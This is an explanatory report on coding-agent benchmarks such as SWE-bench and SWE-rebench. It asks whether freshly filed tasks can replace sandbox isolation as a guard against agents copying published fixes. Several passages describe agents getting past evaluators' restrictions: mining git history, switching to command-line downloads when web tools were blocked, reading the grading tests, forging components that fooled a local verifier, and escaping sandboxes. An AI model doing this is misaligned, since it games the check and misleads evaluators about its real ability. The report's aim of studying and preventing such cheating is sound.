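# Fresh tasks without published solutions as an alternative to sandbox isolation

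## How agents find published solutions, and what isolation prevents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that each have a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Many benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved in public, because they come with a ready way to check answers. But the solutions are public too, so an agent with access to the internet or a software project's recorded history can often find a solution and copy it instead of working it out.

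The usual way to keep agents from copying published solutions is to isolate them, by removing or blocking their routes to those solutions. Another is to set tasks too new to have published solutions, drawn from newly filed software issues, fresh contest problems and events that have not happened yet. Whether such tasks can replace isolation depends first on what isolation does and how much agents copy without it.

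### One task, from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many coding benchmarks for agents now follow. Its tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss open-source code. Users file issues there, which are bug reports or feature requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the maintainers merge into the project if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

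OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the wording and the fix of a small task from the web framework Django. Django was accepting usernames that ended in a newline because it checked them against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` also matches just before a final newline. The human fix changed two places in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string.

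The agent starts with the issue text and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. The evaluator withholds the reference fix, which is the human-written code change that resolved the issue, and the tests that will grade the agent's version (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The agent edits the code and submits a patch, a file listing the changed lines. The verifier applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly repaired code. For the username task, such a test would submit a name with a trailing newline and expect Django to refuse it. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, which checks that the repair hasn't broken something elsewhere. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

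Most tasks are slightly bigger than this one. The average reference fix in SWE-bench edits about 33 lines in one or two files, in a codebase of about 438,000 lines. OpenAI had software engineers screen tasks for fairness to produce SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500. The engineers judged that about nine in ten of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

The verifier tests only the finished code, so an agent that works out the `\Z` fix by reasoning gets the same score as one that downloads the current version of Django and reads the corrected line.

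### Remembering an answer and looking one up

A published fix can reach an agent in two ways. The first is training contamination, in which the model remembers a fix that was in its training data. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question other models for up to 15 turns to draw out details of particular tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the issue's details, the new pattern and the line numbers of the change when given only the ID of the username task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on other tasks. These are the most striking cases from a search designed to find them, so they show that models memorised some fixes, but not how many. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of this contamination and partly because many of the tests were faulty.

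The other way is run-time contamination, in which the agent finds the solution while working on the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, calls this solution contamination and defines it as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the real situation would offer. For example, a programmer fixing a bug can read the manual but not a fix that hasn't been written yet. CAISI adds that this can happen even when training contamination is impossible because the task is newer than the model.

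Memorised solutions and solutions found online need different remedies. Choosing tasks dated after a model's training cutoff (the date after which nothing entered its training data) prevents memorisation, but an agent can still search the web for solutions. Cutting network access stops that search at test time but does not remove what the model memorised during training. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) concede this limit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which describes a tightly sealed edition of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks.

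According to CAISI's *Background*, the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have guessed an unstated one. A score meant to measure debugging is therefore wrong if it partly measures searching, even though "cheating" may seem a harsh word for a lookup when nobody told the agent not to look.

### The routes to a published fix

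In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe three ways agents find published solutions. They encountered these one after another at the AI company Poolside, after the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training jumped suspiciously.

The closest place for an agent to find a published solution is inside the task itself. Programmers track changes with git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit, along with the files. To build a task, an evaluator copies the current repository and restores the files to their state before the fix. The later commits, including the fix, stay in the copy unless somebody deletes them. In one of Poolside's examples, the agent searched the whole history for the name of a function mentioned in its task, found a later commit that changed it, and printed the full set of edits. That takes two or three ordinary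 commands that programmers use every day for legitimate work.

After Poolside pruned the history, its agent tried to download the original project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives, another code host and package registries, the public collections from which programmers install software. Not all of these attempts worked. Registries are a problem because any release made after the fix contains it.

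### How often agents copy

The first careful counts of cheating were reassuring. In November 2025 CAISI published a search through its past evaluations that used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer received the record of a run, its score, the intended solution, and a list of known tricks with examples, then rated its confidence that the run involved cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case when the average rating reached 5, and people checked every successful case it reported.

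Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must extract a secret string from a vulnerable system. The reviewers found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken three solutions from online write-ups and that its predecessor, o3, had taken one. Only the more recent and more capable models looked up solutions on Cybench. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per model, o3 twice read a newer version of the code on the way to a successful answer, and the other four models never did. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's summary of the work, Hamin and Edelman put the rates at 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and call both figures lower bounds.

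Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, reported a much worse figure in 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at the model's "max" effort setting. The auditor was again an AI agent. It saw the problem statement and the full record of each run, but not whether the run had passed, and classified whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. Opus had done so in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history.

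Jain then closed both routes and ran the tasks again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

If 63% of the successes were retrievals, that is about 400 tasks, yet isolation reduced the number Opus 4.8 solved by only about 100. So the model could apparently solve around three in four of the retrieved tasks without looking them up. This assumes that the audited runs are also the scored ones, and that few tasks went from fail to pass under isolation. Dan and colleagues measured this more directly on the same benchmark. A frontier model they do not name copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of those, about two in three, after they blocked GitHub. Copying therefore raises the score by much less than its frequency suggests,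 but it does not raise every model's score equally, which makes the scores less reliable for comparing models.

Part of the drop might also come from losing documentation, which Cursor's closed set-up removed along with the fixes. A model that had used the web honestly would then lose points too. The tiny loss for Opus 4.6 is some evidence against this, at least for that model. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon's cloud division, provide better evidence in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They compared the public SWE-Bench Pro environments with copies that had identical files but no later git history, so nothing legitimate was missing. In the table, rows marked "history and web" come from Jain, and rows marked "later history" come from Gupta and colleagues. SWE-bench Multilingual is a sister benchmark covering several programming languages.

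| Benchmark | Model | Routes closed | Open score (%) | Closed score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | history and web | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | history and web | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
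| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | later history | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | later history | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | later history | 54.00 | 54.50 | −0.50 |

The results for Opus 4.6 are odd. Its score barely fell in Cursor's test, which closed both routes, but fell nearly seven points in Amazon's, which closed only one. The most likely explanation is that the instructions differed. Jain notes that the size of the gaps depended on the prompts, and that models told to keep working without stopping made more attempts to find the answer. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a target of roughly 50 or 100 tool calls, which would push an agent to keep searching. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle whether the instructions explain the difference, but Gupta and colleagues did show that wording can change scores considerably.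 When they told two Qwen models to inspect the git history, the models' scores rose 17 and 21 points above those in the cleaned environments.

Jain's conclusion that newer models copy far more than older ones is plausible but not firmly established. GPT models did not show the same escalation in his runs. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a later model than any Jain tested, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code host. The rate at which agents look things up depends on the combination of model, prompt and set-up, so an evaluator cannot assume that a low rate in one case will carry over to another.

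Cursor also has an interest in the findings, because it sells Composer in competition with the models it audited, and the article recommends benchmarks built from non-public code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. That interest and the lack of a reported error rate for Jain's auditor are reasons to read the headline figure with care. However, Cursor's own model has the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, and the teams at Scale AI and Amazon independently found the same kind of leak.

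### How isolation works, and what it takes away

Evaluators usually close two routes to published solutions, the git history and the network. Jain deletes the git history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single new commit, and restores the original only for scoring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes in *SWE-bench Verified* how it removes only the history that came after the original issue.

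The milder version keeps old commits, which programmers consult to learn why code looks the way it does, but these can leak solutions too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found the fix for a Go package's security bug in the preserved history. It also warns that when a bug recurs, an older commit may already contain the fix. Its remedy is a repository with a single commit.

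Evaluators can block an agent's network access entirely or restrict it to an allow-list, a list of permitted addresses with everything else blocked. Epoch AI allows no access. Jain's allow-list includes package registries so that the agent can install software. He calls it a best-effort control, which seems right, because CAISI had already caught o3 using a package manager to install the newest version of a library and read the corrected source. Dan and colleagues permit a connection only to the model. Under this restriction, some agents that could no longer download a component forged one, and the forgeries passed when the verifier ran in the agent's own workspace but failed once Dan and colleagues graded each patch in a clean copy.

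A rule in the prompt takes less work than any of this. Adams and colleagues told their agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, and in early tests this reduced the copying but did not stop it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a rule backed by a penalty. Where the researchers could not disable the commands that display history, they searched the record of each run afterwards and failed any otherwise successful run that had used them. This catches copied fixes, but it also fails an agent that only checked when a function last changed.

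The resources an agent loses in isolation depend on the task. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents in CAISI's runs used the internet most often to install software packages. On hacking challenges, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, as a human competitor would. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline, but to let agents on cyber evaluations install packages and visit a few approved sites.

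Isolation can also hide part of the problem statement from the agent. Issues often contain links and screenshots, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that its ban on web access may keep an agent from recovering the full context. This hardly matters for most projects, since only about 2% of SWE-bench issues embed an image, but the share is 32% for the plotting library matplotlib.

Other tasks cannot be done in isolation at all. One in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires the agent to download a video from YouTube. Adams and colleagues found that even blocking GitHub caused problems, because their own software needed the site to set up the agent and run the verifier, and because programmers normally read the source code of their dependencies. They also describe an agent that was asked to reconstruct a graphics program, found a well-known small program of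 the same kind on its author's website, and drew on it without copying it. No blocklist could judge whether that was acceptable. Much of programming involves finding solved problems that resemble one's own, so testing an agent in isolation does not show how it will perform at a real job with internet access.

Besides keeping answers out, isolation keeps the agent away from other people's computers. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reviewed 2026 incidents at four AI companies in which isolation failed in both respects. Some agents got out onto the live internet during cybersecurity tests, and an overly broad allow-list let Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetch benchmark answers from GitHub. Removing the answers from the internet would have helped only in the Kimi K3 case.

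### Tasks with no answer to hide

Fresh tasks are meant to keep agents from finding published solutions without isolating them. If no solution exists anywhere, the evaluator can leave the web open, and the agent can read manuals, install packages and search without finding the fix. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues noted that new issues keep arriving and proposed testing each model on issues created after its training date. This keeps the model from recalling the fix from training, but an agent can still look it up, because every SWE-bench task is built from a merged fix. The same holds for SWE-rebench, a later benchmark that keeps collecting recent issues. To prevent lookup through the choice of task, the evaluator has to use an issue before anyone has fixed it. However, benchmarks take their tests from the pull request that fixes the issue, such as the one that added `\Z` to Django, so an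 unfixed issue does not yet have those tests.

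## Why a task can be new to the model and already solved online

A fresh task can meet two separate conditions. It meets the memory condition if the task and its solution both appeared after the model's training cutoff, so the model cannot have learned the solution in training. It meets the lookup condition if the agent's run ends before anyone publishes a solution, so the agent has none to find. A task can meet the memory condition for one model and fail it for a newer model with a later cutoff. Once someone publishes a solution, every later run fails the lookup condition, whichever model is used.

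Suppose a model's training data ends at time C, the first solution becomes public at time S, and the run ends at time R. C always comes before R, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can run it. If the run ends before S, the agent cannot look up the solution, and the model cannot remember it unless the developer trained on unpublished material. But if C < S < R, the solution is too new for the model to remember and already online for the agent to find.

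### One issue on a calendar

The table tracks an invented issue, with dates chosen to resemble a real monthly round of SWE-rebench. Each row gives the conditions a run would face if it ended that day.

| Date | Event | Memory condition | Lookup condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | The model's training data ends | – | – |
| 3 February 2026 | A user files the issue | holds | holds |
| 6 February | A commenter points to the faulty line | holds | doubtful |
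| 10 February | A contributor proposes a fix in a pull request | holds | fails |
| 17 February | The maintainers merge the fix | holds | fails |
| 2 March | The evaluator collects the task | holds | fails |
| 20 March | The agent attempts the task | holds | fails |

The lookup condition fails a week before the merge, when the contributor opens the pull request. On a public project, anyone can read the pull request from that point, and it normally stays readable even if the maintainers reject it. The merge copies the already public fix to more places, such as the main code and later package releases.

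The comment of 6 February is harder to classify. A comment that names the faulty line saves the agent from having to find it, and one that includes a few lines of code may contain the whole fix. A cautious evaluator would treat this comment as the end of the unsolved window, which is the time between a task becoming available and its first solution becoming publicly retrievable. The window in this example is three days.

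Sometimes a task is never without a published solution, because the person who files the issue also suggests one. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the ten leading submissions consistently solved, even though the fixes were probably not in the models' training data. The issue text hinted at the solution in 21 of them, but in none of the 25 comparable tasks that the submissions consistently failed. One issue asked for the web framework Flask to raise a `ValueError` when a component has an empty name, and the human fix does exactly that. By CAISI's definition this is not contamination, since a programmer fixing the bug would read the same text, but it makes the task weaker evidence that an agent can work out a repair itself.

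The memory condition also holds only for a limited time. A model with a training cutoff in June 2026 could have been trained on the fix in the table, because companies that train models on code usually collect recent copies of each project, and a merged fix tends to stay in the code. Wu and colleagues searched for the fixes from six bug-fixing benchmarks in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023, and found 62% to 79% of each benchmark's fixes.

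### What SWE-rebench's freshness covers

SWE-rebench's maintainers say they built it to replace SWE-bench partly because the older benchmark's dataset is static and at risk of contamination. In *SWE-rebench*, a talk about running the benchmark at the cloud company Nebius, Badertdinov (2026) argues that splitting tasks by date is the only way to keep an open benchmark free of contamination. Each month his team takes issues from the previous month and evaluates about thirty models on them.

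The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) marks in red any result that includes tasks created before the model's release. This is stricter than a rule based on the training cutoff, because a model's training data ends before its release. For example, the leaderboard's version of GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, so all February tasks count as suspect for it, although OpenAI may well have stopped collecting training data months earlier.

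These precautions address memorization. SWE-rebench builds its tasks from merged fixes, as SWE-bench does, so none of its tasks can meet the lookup condition. The leaderboard links to the pull requests so that visitors can inspect them. Its February 2026 round contains 57 problems from 46 repositories, dated between 1 February and 1 March. The team added seven models on 20 March and five more entries on 15 April, more than six weeks after the newest task. The same fixes are online when a later agent is tested, and other sites have had more time to copy them.

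Badertdinov describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took advantage of this. The team had left the later git history in its copies of the projects, and Claude Code found the fix there and copied it. After the team deleted that history, Claude Code used its web tool to open the original discussion on GitHub. When the team restricted that tool, the agent downloaded the same discussion from the command line and then read the current version of the project's tests, so it had both the solution and the verifier.

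Badertdinov expects other agents to behave the same way and suspects that stronger models will do it more. His team now reviews the records of completed runs and is still looking for better controls.

According to the settings published with the February round, the team switches off the built-in web search in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Junie, a coding agent from the software company JetBrains, had no setting for this, so the team checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web search "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". That is a large exception, because the maintainers merged the fix into that repository.

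Switching off built-in search also leaves other routes open. Claude Code kept its command line, which it had earlier used to download the GitHub discussion, so the team still depends on blocking network access or reviewing the records. The restriction also caused Claude Code to fail one or two of the 47 tasks in the November 2025 round, because it tried to use a prohibited tool or waited for a user's approval and then timed out.

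A few undetected lookups would be enough to change the rankings. With 57 tasks, an agent that solves one extra task in all five of its runs gains about 1.75 percentage points. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth with 60.0%, a difference of roughly three tasks.

SWE-rebench therefore combines fresh tasks with restrictions. The tasks' dates keep the fixes out of the models' memory, while the pruned history, disabled search and reviews are meant to keep the agents from finding them. Epoch AI relies on isolation alone to prevent lookups on the much older SWE-bench Verified. Its full network block would also prevent them on last month's issues, where freshness would add protection against remembered answers.

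### New dates on old content

Even the memory condition is hard to verify, because a project created last month may contain code from years ago. Wu and colleagues tested for this on RepoBench, a benchmark in which a model completes a line of code that depends on another file in the same project. They used a version with 5,054 questions from 580 repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023. This period has minimal overlap with the three tested models' reported training data, so the repositories should have been new to them.

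Wu and colleagues' method, BenchChecker, needs only a model's text output, so it also works on models whose developers keep the training data and internal probabilities private. It first finds passages that recur within a repository, since models memorise repeated text more readily. In each passage, it selects a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the preceding text. The researchers give the model the passage up to that word and record a hit if any of the model's responses contains that exact word.

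A model will sometimes guess correctly even on code it has never seen. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate a rate of lucky hits, P₀, and calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce at least k hits in n attempts:

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For instance, 20 attempts with a lucky-hit rate of 10% would produce two hits on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time. In practice they also give more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

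At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, BenchChecker flagged 68 repositories for GPT-4o, 78 for CodeLlama-34B and 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite. Wu and colleagues report this as approximately 15% of the repositories, though the counts are 12% to 14% of the 580. Some of the flags could be due to chance, since a 5% threshold would flag about 29 repositories even if the models had seen none, but every model's count is more than twice that.

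Wu and colleagues attribute this to reused code. One repository that BenchChecker flagged for all three models collects several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Their validation runs on models with public training data also support this explanation. In about 90% of the cases where BenchChecker wrongly reported that a model had trained on a newer repository, the cause was older code reused in that repository.

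The models also completed lines exactly right more often in the flagged repositories, by up to 60%. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because copied teaching code is often conventional and may be easy to complete anyway. A flag also applies to a whole repository, so it does not show that a model had memorised the answer to a particular question. The three models are old, and the rate for current ones could be quite different. But whenever copied code contains the answer, it breaks both conditions, because the older copy was available for training and can still be looked up.

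Wu and colleagues also used BenchChecker to estimate how much memorization raises scores on SWE-bench Verified. They added a check for whether each fix was already in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, comparing the changed lines with the code at that date and running the task's tests where the comparison was unclear. After they removed the tasks a model had probably seen, the best GPT-4 submission's score fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and the best Claude 4 submission's fell from 76.8% to 70.1%.

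Each drop is partly due to the remaining tasks being harder on average. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but 14% of the tasks left for Claude 4. Among tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, Claude 4's success rate barely changed. Remembered fixes thus seem to matter less for newer models, but Jain's audit at Cursor suggested that newer models look up more fixes. If both trends hold, whether a model can look up a fix is becoming more important than whether it remembers one.

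New mathematics problems can also have earlier versions online. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on contests soon after they take place, reasoning that the organisers have already vetted the problems for originality. They then used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions. Similar versions were online for eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest for the US olympiad, and for one in 30 in the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Most of the matches were on question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange. One concerned the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 9 in a grid of three rows and nine columns.

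Balunovic and colleagues say that these are mostly easier problems and do not affect the overall results. The AIME has two papers of 15 problems in roughly increasing difficulty, and no match comes from the last five of either paper, which supports their claim. The strongest models scored above 90%, which leaves little room for old pages to have helped them. The models also had no web access, so an old page could help only if they had memorized it. An agent with a browser could search for the page, and even a version of the problem with different numbers might show it the method.

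### Checking a new task for an old answer

An evaluator can catch many of these cases before accepting a task. The checks below start with the quickest.

1. Read the issue and everything attached to it, including comments, linked pull requests and rejected proposals. The date that matters is that of the earliest item that gives the answer away, which may be the issue itself. Search the task's own files as well. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that had ended up in their environment by accident.

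2. Search the web for older versions of the problem, using the error message and function names for a software issue, or a paraphrase and the particular numbers for a mathematics problem. One search may not be enough. Two of the eight AIME matches came from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher outside the MathArena team.

3. Look for copied code by searching other projects for distinctive lines from the files involved. BenchChecker can add evidence about whether a particular model has seen the code, but it does not directly cover answers in issue descriptions or other prose.

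4. Compare forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately. Someone may have fixed the bug in a fork before anyone reported it to the original project. Wu and colleagues found that The Stack v2 contained some fixes that were no longer in the original projects at its cutoff, about 3% of those in the Python benchmarks and 10% in the Java ones. They attribute this to outdated copies and forks. For an active fork, the evaluator can compare the function named in the issue with the original and read any differences.

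These searches are least reliable when nobody has fixed the issue yet, because the evaluator can search only for the symptoms. Once the maintainers merge a fix, the evaluator can search again for the lines of code in it and discard any run if the answer was already online when it took place.

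## Building tasks from newly filed issues

Evaluators who refresh a coding benchmark from GitHub nearly always start from merged fixes, as SWE-bench did. Much of this process also works for unfixed issues, but some steps require a fix that doesn't exist yet.

### How SWE-rebench turns pull requests into tasks

SWE-rebench has one of the best documented pipelines. Badertdinov and eight colleagues at Nebius described it in 2025. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, drawn from more than 30,000 projects that consist mostly of Python code and have licences permitting reuse. They then kept only the pull requests that met these conditions:

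- The issue counts as resolved and the maintainers merged the pull request. Without a merged fix, there is no accepted solution to take tests from.
- The pull request resolves only one issue. If it resolved several, an agent that had read one issue would face tests for the others too.
- The issue's description is longer than 10 characters, which removes little more than empty reports.
- The pull request adds or changes tests and also changes other code.
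- The pull request touches between 1 and 15 files, which excludes sweeping rewrites.

About 153,400 candidates remained, roughly a third. The team doesn't report how many candidates each filter removed, but the test requirement probably accounts for a large share. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) counted tests in a different collection of Python projects, each with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Only 28% of the pull requests that met limits on size and description included test changes.

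Next, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picked out the files likely to hold each project's installation instructions and wrote an installation recipe from them. The recipe listed the Python version, the packages and the command that runs the tests. If it failed, the model revised it using the error log. The team allowed up to three recipes per task and got a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects. They also tried an agent that installs projects interactively. It succeeded on 8 of 18 SWE-bench tasks, the same number as the simpler method with three recipes, but used far more computing power, so they kept the simpler method.

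Each remaining task had to pass a before-and-after check like SWE-bench's. At least one of the pull request's tests had to fail on the old code, and the reference fix had to make every failing test pass without breaking any that already passed. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, or 4.7% of the original pull requests. The team also recorded the exact version of every installed package, because a later update could break a task.

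The before-and-after check confirms that the tests accept the reference fix, but the tests may still reject other correct fixes. For example, a test might call a new function that is named in the fix but not in the issue, so an agent could pass only by guessing the name. Such a test usually produces a recognisable error on the old code, and the pipeline records these errors so that users can exclude the affected tasks.

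To catch other faults, the team trained a version of the same Qwen model to imitate the human judgements behind SWE-bench Verified. The model labels each task for difficulty, clarity of the issue, and whether the tests accept other valid solutions. The team tested the labels on 413 examples. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Label | Model's accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
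|---|---|---|
| Takes more than an hour | 81% | 76% |
| Issue is clear | 79% | 80% |
| Tests are fair | 67% | 56% |

The clarity label is no more accurate than calling every issue clear, and the model labelled only 20% of the unclear issues correctly. The other two labels are somewhat informative, but filtering by test fairness will still leave many faulty tasks.

The team applied stricter limits to the benchmark itself. A fix could change at most three files, the issue had to be in English and 16 to 1,000 words long, and the model had to rate the difficulty as low to moderate. These limits left 294 tasks from 169 projects in the 2025 paper. A successor pipeline, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), extends the collection to languages other than Python.

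### Letting an agent build the environment

Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) write in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* that installation is the slowest part of building these benchmarks by hand. An earlier dataset, SWE-Gym, required more than 200 hours of human work for its environments alone.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, used an agent called RepoLaunch for this work. RepoLaunch reads the project's instructions, chooses a base image (a ready-made system with the right version of Python), and opens a command line inside it. It then installs packages, runs the tests and responds to errors. If it gets stuck, it can search the web or the project's issues. A second agent runs the tests to check the result and sends failures back for another try.

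Old projects often fail to install because the package installer fetches the newest version of each package, even when it is incompatible with the old code. Zhang and colleagues solved this by routing the installer through a server that offers only packages released before the code's date. They also repeated the before-and-after check several times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results, since some tests pass or fail at random.

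The SWE-bench-Live benchmark starts from a narrower set of projects than SWE-rebench. Each needs more than 1,000 stars, more than 200 issues and pull requests, and more than 200 forks. Of the 2,609 projects that met these thresholds and the licence requirements, 93 contributed to the first release, which had 1,319 tasks from January 2024 to April 2025. By June 2025 SWE-bench-Live (2025) had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects. Since September 2025 its team has planned to add 50 newly checked issues a month, according to the SWE-bench-Live release notes. In 2026 the team released editions for other programming languages and for Windows.

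The monthly additions go into the full test set. The team froze the two smaller sets, called lite and verified, to keep leaderboard comparisons fair and affordable. A new model's score on a frozen set can be compared with older scores, but the set's tasks become less fresh over time, as in any fixed benchmark.

Installing a project is easier when the issue is still open, because the evaluator can use the same current package versions as the project's developers instead of reconstructing an old environment. The evaluator still has to save the current environment, because grading may happen months later.

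### Why scores fall on fresh tasks

Badertdinov's team compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, running each model five times. All seven scored lower on the fresh SWE-rebench tasks. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2 | 21.9 |
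| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |

These models are outdated, but the comparison still shows how hard such a gap is to interpret. The two DeepSeek rows look most like contamination. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the two were indistinguishable on fresh tasks. Some of the newer model's progress may therefore have been specific to SWE-bench, either because its training data included the fixes or because its developers had trained it on similar tasks.

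However, the two benchmarks also differ in quality. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company recruited 93 software developers to screen the benchmark's tasks. SWE-rebench relies on filters and on labels that miss most unclear issues. Badertdinov's team acknowledges that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which can lower scores. A model with no memory of either benchmark would probably do better on SWE-bench Verified.

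Difficulty also differs, and SWE-bench-Live provides better data on it. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run under the same settings on both benchmarks, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. But the average reference fix in SWE-bench-Live is larger, changing about 103 lines in more than three files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files in the original SWE-bench. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, and under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines or at least three files. A few very large fixes raise the SWE-bench-Live average (the median is 24 lines), so size may not explain the whole gap.

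Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers have overfitted agents to SWE-bench by tuning them to its particular tasks and projects. As evidence, they note that the agent solved 23% of the new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 19% of those from other projects, although the familiar projects were larger. This is some evidence of an advantage on familiar projects, but that advantage is much smaller than the gap between the two benchmarks, since even on familiar projects the agent scored far below its 43% on SWE-bench Verified.

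The success rate was fairly stable across issues dated from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, which is evidence against a large effect from remembered fixes, at least within SWE-bench-Live. Anthropic released this version of Claude in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but not those from the end of the period. If the model had been solving many tasks from memory, it should have done worse on the later ones.

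SWE-bench's own tasks could still be a special case, because people have copied and discussed them far more than ordinary fixes. OpenAI later found that models were more likely to succeed on SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the issues left out. Contamination therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, but these comparisons can't show how much. A better test would be to screen fresh tasks by hand to the same standard as SWE-bench Verified, then compare models' success rates on tasks from the two sets with fixes of similar size.

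### Why an unfixed issue has no verifier

Both pipelines take the tests and the solution from the same pull request, so the solution is already public by the time the evaluator has the tests.

One way round this is delayed grading, which means fixing the agent's answer before any solution exists and scoring it once the tests are known. For a software issue, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator chooses an open issue, checks that nobody has published an answer, and saves a copy of the project.
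2. The evaluator builds the environment, confirms that the project's existing tests run, and saves the exact package versions.
3. The agent attempts the issue, with internet access if the evaluator wants to allow it. The evaluator stores the resulting patch with a timestamp and allows no further changes.
4. The evaluator waits until the maintainers merge a fix with tests, or until a deadline set in advance.
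5. The evaluator puts the new tests through the before-and-after check with the maintainers' fix, then runs them on the agent's patch.

The last step is hard because the project keeps changing while the evaluator waits for the maintainers' fix, and the new tests may depend on code that didn't exist when the agent ran. The evaluator can first try the maintainers' fix and tests on the saved copy of the project. If the fix passes there, the evaluator can run the tests on the agent's patch. If it doesn't, the evaluator can move the agent's patch to the newer code, but the patch may then fail because of unrelated changes.

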